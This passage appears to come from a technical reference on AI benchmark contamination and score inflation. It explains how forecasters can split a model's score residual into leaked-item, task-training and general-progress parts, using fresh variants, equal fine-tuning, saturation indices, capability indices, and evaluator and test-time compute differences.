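All these scores also come from before June 2026, when Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, while one that has memorized the official answer is marked right. Such errors should have made any memorization by OpenAI's models easier to see on Tier 4, but there was no sign of it.

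Epoch AI also lets the models search the web during the test, because the problems are not public. It reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Using earlier work is a legitimate way to do mathematics, but a rise in the score can then partly reflect better searching.

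Later scores are more informative than these early splits. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and 97.6% matches 40 of the other 41. Unless OpenAI has gained access to more than the original 28 problems, at least 13 of the 41 were hidden from it, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of those.

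Leaked solutions can't explain a result like that. Practice might explain some of it, since OpenAI could have written or commissioned problems like the 28 it owns. But research-level problems differ from one another far more than grade-school word problems do, so they are harder to solve by learning a pattern.

### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

If leaked questions were the main reason for high scores, benchmarks with private test data should take longer to saturate than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) checked this across 60 language benchmarks, counting a benchmark as saturated when its scores can no longer reliably separate the best models.

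Their saturation index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

index = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are too close together to rank and close to 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, the best model had 99.2% and the fifth had 98.2%. With an SE of 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

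By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. Saturation was similar for the 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent it. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so.

Four private benchmarks are weak support for that conclusion. If hiding the data cut the true rate of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, which would look like no effect. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from privacy than against a moderate one.

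The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so MATH-500 counts as 22 questions. If they used all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, which they would class as low. They found that using the full number of questions moves more than 80% of benchmarks into a different category but hardly changes their order, so the comparison between public and private benchmarks is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

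Saturation also doesn't show that scores are inflated. The top models can have similar scores because they have all mastered the task, memorized the answers, or got stuck at the same point. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 even though the best models scored only about 79%.

Even so, the result is evidence that leaked questions are not the main cause of high scores. A model can't recall answers that were never published, so if recall explained most of the gains, scores on private tests should have been much lower than scores on public ones. The FrontierMath results suggest the same for mathematics, and the results on SWE-bench Pro's private tasks suggest it for coding.

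Keeping test data private does much less to prevent training on the test task, as newer models' lead on GPQA showed. Benchmark creators normally describe a private test's format and publish some sample questions, from which a developer can produce thousands of similar ones.

A hidden test set can show little about whether a higher score comes from better reasoning or from practice on similar problems. One example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Akhtar and colleagues listed it among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The foundation tests models on puzzles it doesn't publish, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. But anyone can download hundreds of practice puzzles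 in the same format, and either better reasoning or enough practice with coloured grids would produce a high score on the hidden ones.

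## How can a forecaster separate the targeted part of a residual from the rest?

A forecaster can separate out much of the targeted part by comparing three residuals for the same model: one on the public benchmark, one on a fresh variant, and one on the fresh variant after every model has had the same task training. The residual shrinks at each step if part of it came from targeting.

### A worked example

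The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster tests a group of older models on a public benchmark and on a fresh variant of it, then fits a compute scaling law to each set of scores. At the new model's compute, the laws predict 60% on the public benchmark and 58% on the fresh variant. The new model scores 75% and 66%.

The forecaster then fine-tunes all the models, old and new, on the same practice data, tests them on the fresh variant again and refits the law. The law now predicts 68% for the new model, which scores 70%.

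| | Public benchmark | Fresh variant | Fresh variant after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60% | 58% | 68% |
| New model's score | 75% | 66% | 70% |
| Residual | 15 points | 8 points | 2 points |

The residual falls from 15 points to 8 on the fresh variant, so 7 points are specific to the public items. Those 7 could come from recalled answers, habits that suit only the original wording, or a lucky choice of checkpoint. Equal fine-tuning cuts the other 8 points to 2, so 6 points reflect training on the test task. The last 2 points are unexplained and may be general progress or an error in the forecast.

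If P and F are the new model's scores on the public benchmark and the fresh variant, and P̂ and F̂ are the forecasts, the item-specific part is

(P − P̂) − (F − F̂) = (P − F) − (P̂ − F̂).

The right-hand side is the new model's public–fresh gap minus the gap expected from older models, or 9 − 2 = 7 points. This difference works like the Inflation Score, with the older models' trend as the baseline.

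Subtracting the expected gap matters because the new questions may be harder for every model. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found an extreme case in HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Clean models scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions than on the originals, because rewording the deliberately misleading wrong answers made the questions harder. Without the subtraction, a forecaster would have concluded that nearly every model was contaminated.

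Their results also show why the second test should consist of newly written questions. Xiao and Cheng analysed models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. For models trained on reworded copies, comparing scores on the original and reworded questions gave a corrected gap of −9.1 points, so this comparison missed the leak. Comparing scores on the reworded and newly written questions gave a gap of 33.4 points.

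The 6 points removed by fine-tuning are harder to interpret than the 7 points specific to the public items. As with GSM8K, the 6 points may include real progress if the practice data taught the older models new skills. If the older models had too little practice to catch up, the last 2 points still include some of the effect of task training.

### Why a zero gap doesn't show general progress

Suppose another new model with the same compute scores 75% on the public benchmark and 73% on the fresh variant. Both residuals are 15 points, so the item-specific part is zero. If equal fine-tuning cuts the residual to 2 points, 13 of the 15 points came from task training rather than general progress.

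As with MuSR, practice that raises scores on the original benchmark also raises scores on a fresh variant in the same style. Subtracting one residual from the other therefore cancels the effect of practice, along with anything else that raises both scores equally.

### Which test exposes which route

In the table, a test exposes a route to a higher score if the new model's lead over the trend set by older models shrinks on that test.

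| Test | Contamination | Benchmark-adjacent data | Training on the test task | Choosing data or checkpoints by score | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh variant | Mostly | Partly | No | Lucky checkpoints only | The new questions differ in difficulty |
| Same questions in a changed format | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the practice was in the old format | Partly | The new format suits some models better |
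| Equal fine-tuning of all models | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | The practice teaches real skills |
| Later edition of a yearly exam | Mostly | Partly | No | Lucky checkpoints only | One year's exam is harder than another's |
| Unrelated benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it shares the format | Yes | The models differ in what they are really good at |

As with MMLU, practice on other questions can't teach the older models leaked answers, and changing the format removes only the benefit of memorizing details specific to the old format, such as the correct option's letter.

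A forecaster can use a later exam as a fresh variant without writing new questions, but most exams, like AIME, are too short to measure a gap of a few points in one model's scores.

An unrelated benchmark exposes the most routes but can't show which one a developer used. It is most useful if developers could not have prepared for it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that AI systems have improved at its set of puzzles from an unnamed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. On one of Epoch AI's programming benchmarks, systems also do nearly as well in rarely used languages as in common ones. Both results are evidence that some recent progress is general, but they don't show how much of a residual on another benchmark that progress explains.

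### How observational laws can hide inflation

The discussion so far assumes a forecast based on compute. An observational scaling law instead predicts one benchmark score from others, so inflation shared by many benchmarks raises both the forecast and the actual score.

Suppose a law fitted to older models predicts a model's score on a fifth benchmark as its average on four others minus 5 points. (These numbers are also invented, and a real law weights the inputs and uses an S-shaped curve.) Without any targeting, a new model would average 60% on the four inputs and score 55% on the fifth. Targeting a benchmark would add 12 points to the model's score on it.

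| Benchmarks the developer targeted | Average of the four inputs | Forecast for the fifth | Score on the fifth | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| The fifth only | 60% | 55% | 67% | +12 points |
| All five | 72% | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| The four inputs only | 72% | 67% | 55% | −12 points |
| One of the inputs | 63% | 58% | 55% | −3 points |

When the developer targets all five benchmarks, every score is 12 points too high and the residual is zero. When the developer targets only the four input benchmarks, the score on the fifth falls 12 points below forecast, although it is the only accurate score. A forecaster might then mistake the shortfall for a weakness in the model.

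A compute law would not have this problem, because its forecasts don't depend on the new model's other scores. If it predicted 60% on each of the four input benchmarks and 55% on the fifth, targeting all five would leave a 12-point residual on each. But a better training recipe could produce the same pattern.

Using both kinds of law with an untargeted benchmark helps to distinguish general progress from shared inflation. If the surplus is general progress, scores on the untargeted benchmark should rise with the others and match the observational forecast. If it is shared inflation, they should fall below that forecast. One such shortfall is weak evidence of inflation, because the benchmark may test something the model is bad at. Shortfalls on several untargeted benchmarks of different kinds would be more convincing.

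The effect depends on which inputs a law relies on. Ruan and colleagues used MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval among their inputs, and their forecasts for multi-step computer tasks relied heavily on HumanEval. A model that had memorized HumanEval would therefore get too high a forecast for those tasks and seem to underperform. When the team predicted GSM8K scores, it removed GSM8K from the inputs, but this doesn't help if the remaining inputs are inflated too.

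Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that observational laws treat benchmark scores as if they had no measurement error, so their general factors fit the quirks of the chosen benchmarks too closely. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences a few underlying abilities, and those abilities influence scores that are measured with error. Kearns reports that this model predicts unseen benchmarks more accurately.

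Kearns also suggests that combining many flawed benchmarks should improve the estimate of an ability. That works when the flaws are independent, since some scores will be too high and others too low. If developers have prepared for all the popular benchmarks at once, the errors will be in the same direction, so combining the scores won't help.

Rankings can't reveal inflation shared by all models either. Among 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, Xiao and Cheng found a correlation of 0.997 between rankings on original and reworded questions. They conclude that contamination mostly raises all scores together without changing the order, but the order would also stay the same without contamination. A forecaster who wants to know how fast scores are really rising needs the size of the inflation, which the rankings don't provide.

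### Does the Epoch Capabilities Index share the weakness?

It does, though the number and variety of its benchmarks offer some protection. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks into a single measure of general ability, and Epoch AI reports it for 264 models. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which models each score as

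score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ is the same as in the compute law. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using compute or release dates.

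If one model has an inflated score on one benchmark, most of the inflation stays in the residual for that score. Inflation on every benchmark raises the model's estimated capability instead.

For example, suppose every benchmark has a slope of 1, and targeting raises a model's score on each from 50% to 60%. The model's estimated capability rises by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 units. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so the inflation would look like nine months of progress. If the slopes were 2, it would look like about four and a half months. If the model had only four scores, the minimum the index requires, and targeting inflated just one of them, its estimated capability would rise by about 0.1 units at a slope of 1.

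Residuals can also stay small when newer models share inflated scores on one benchmark, because the program can fit those scores by estimating a steeper slope for that benchmark.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may overestimate some models because developers can optimize for certain benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some evaluations itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. This limits the harm from developers reporting only their best scores, but it doesn't undo the effect of training for a benchmark.

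Epoch AI found that models rank similarly across benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. One general ability may drive most scores, but Epoch AI also considers another explanation, that developers may work on each area separately and make sure every release improves in all of them. In that case, scores could be inflated across the benchmarks at once, and the correlations alone can't rule this out.

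A large residual is informative, but it can have more than one cause. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic's models specialize in programming. But preparing a model specifically for SWE-bench would produce the same residual as improving its programming overall.

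A forecaster could check for shared inflation by calculating one index from popular public benchmarks and another from private or very new ones. Ho and colleagues say their method allows this kind of benchmark selection. If newer models gained much more on the public index than on the other, targeting would be a likely reason. The main obstacle is data, because the method needs many models scored on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

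### Differences in how evaluators run the test

A new model can also beat its forecast because someone tested it differently from the older models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several sources of variation. The table adds one figure that The Decoder read from Epoch AI's chart and reported in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

| What changed | Benchmark and model | Difference in score |
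|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss | 6 points (74% to 80%) |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | Up to 11 points |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15 points |
| Way of sending requests to the model | tau-bench, a MiniMax model | 23 points, according to MiniMax |
| Company running the model | GPQA-Diamond, GLM-4.6 | About 40 points (around 80% to below 40%) |

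The score differences between scaffolds, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools, are as large as many forecast residuals. The 6-point difference between prompts on GPQA-Diamond may be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 198 questions and repeated runs with the same prompt varied by about as much.

The 40-point difference is close to a worst case. Any company can host an open-weight model, and some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores. It also found that hosts had more trouble with newer models, so a score measured in the week of a model's release may be too low.

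Even a small change in the set of questions can affect a model's score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of technical problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

In the worked example, suppose the new model's developer used a scaffold that adds 5 points. If the forecaster used the same scaffold for the fresh variant, both residuals would include the 5 points and the item-specific part would still be 7. But developers usually report scores only on public benchmarks, and outsiders run the fresh variants with their own software. The 5 points would then appear only in the public residual, and only 2 of the 7 points counted as item-specific would actually be item-specific.

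The forecaster should therefore rerun the public benchmark with the same setup as the fresh variant instead of relying on the developer's score. The older models need the same setup too, or the difference in setup will remain in both residuals.

### Compute at test time

Compute scaling laws usually count only pretraining compute, so if a new model uses far more tokens per question than the older models did, the benefit becomes part of its residual.

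*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this for six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave the models much larger token budgets than evaluators typically use and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget.

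| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks in a command-line interface) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
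| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the team used only 12 problems. On SWE-bench Pro, the typical token budget was already large and the team less than doubled it, so the small gain doesn't mean that tokens are unimportant for programming.

These gains are probably larger than an ordinary evaluation would find. A model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later changed its answer, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each submission was right. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points.

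Extra tokens usually help as much on new questions as on old ones, so they would add to both residuals in the worked example and leave the item-specific part unchanged. Equal fine-tuning would not necessarily remove this benefit either, so it could remain among the unexplained points, and a forecaster might mistake it for progress in pretraining.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal token budgets, over a wide range of budgets. A single small budget can hide real progress, because newer models often make better use of a large one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later models did. A forecaster could calculate the residual at several budgets to see how much of it depends on the extra tokens.

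Reasoning models illustrate how a surplus can arise without targeting. Ho and colleagues found that extrapolating their capability measure from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They attribute this to the spread of reasoning models, which set every new high after October 2024. Their measure depends on benchmark scores, so inflated scores could also account for part of the surplus.

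### How precise the split can be

Sampling error alone makes small parts of a residual hard to measure. If each test in the worked example had 1,000 questions, the item-specific part would have a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% range of roughly 3 to 11 points. With 200 questions each, the range would be −2 to 16 points. Xiao and Cheng estimate that their comparison of original and reworded questions can detect average differences of 3.4 to 5 points, depending on the benchmark.

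The 2 points left over in the example are too small a difference to interpret. Even with 1,000 questions and a perfect scaling law, the 95% range would be about −1 to 5 points. A real scaling law would add its own error, which averaged 6 points in Epoch AI's test. Testing more new models would reduce the sampling error, but an error in the law would affect all of them.

Many developers don't publish how much compute they used. According to one reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the data is much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Zhang and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford could use only models with known compute when they fitted a curve to frontier models' GPQA scores.

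Suppose the new model in the worked example used three times as much compute as the forecaster assumed, and both laws are as steep as the example curve at the start of this reference. The forecasts rise to 71% and 69%, and the residuals fall from 15 and 8 points to about 4 and −3. The item-specific part is still about 7 points, because the mistake affects both forecasts almost equally. So a forecaster with a poor estimate of compute can still measure how much of a score depends on the public items, but can say little about the remaining surplus.

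When scores are high, the separate gains from leaked answers and task training don't sum to their combined gain. Suppose a model would score 80% without either, and each would remove half of its errors. Either one alone raises the score to 90%, a gain of 10 points. Together they raise it to 95%, a gain of 15 points rather than 20. If the forecaster removes them one at a time, the first seems to account for 5 points and the second for 10.

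Using logits reduces this problem. The rise from 80% to 90% is 0.81 logits and the rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75, so the order matters much less. The choice of scale makes little difference in the worked example, where scores are in the middle of the range. The item-specific part is 47% of the public residual in percentage points and 51% in logits.

**Finding a clean comparison group.** Ideally, the older models would have finished training before the benchmark existed. Xiao and Cheng checked 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and found no such model for nine of the benchmarks. In a larger collection of 69 models, the few that met this condition were too weak to compare with the rest. The split therefore usually shows only how much targeting has grown since the older models were trained.

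**Closed models.** Outsiders often can't fine-tune a commercial model, but they can estimate the 7 points in the example by running it on the public benchmark and a fresh variant. The other 8 points would remain a mixture of task training and general progress. Changing the question format or using unrelated benchmarks could suggest which of the two is larger, but would not give a reliable number for either.
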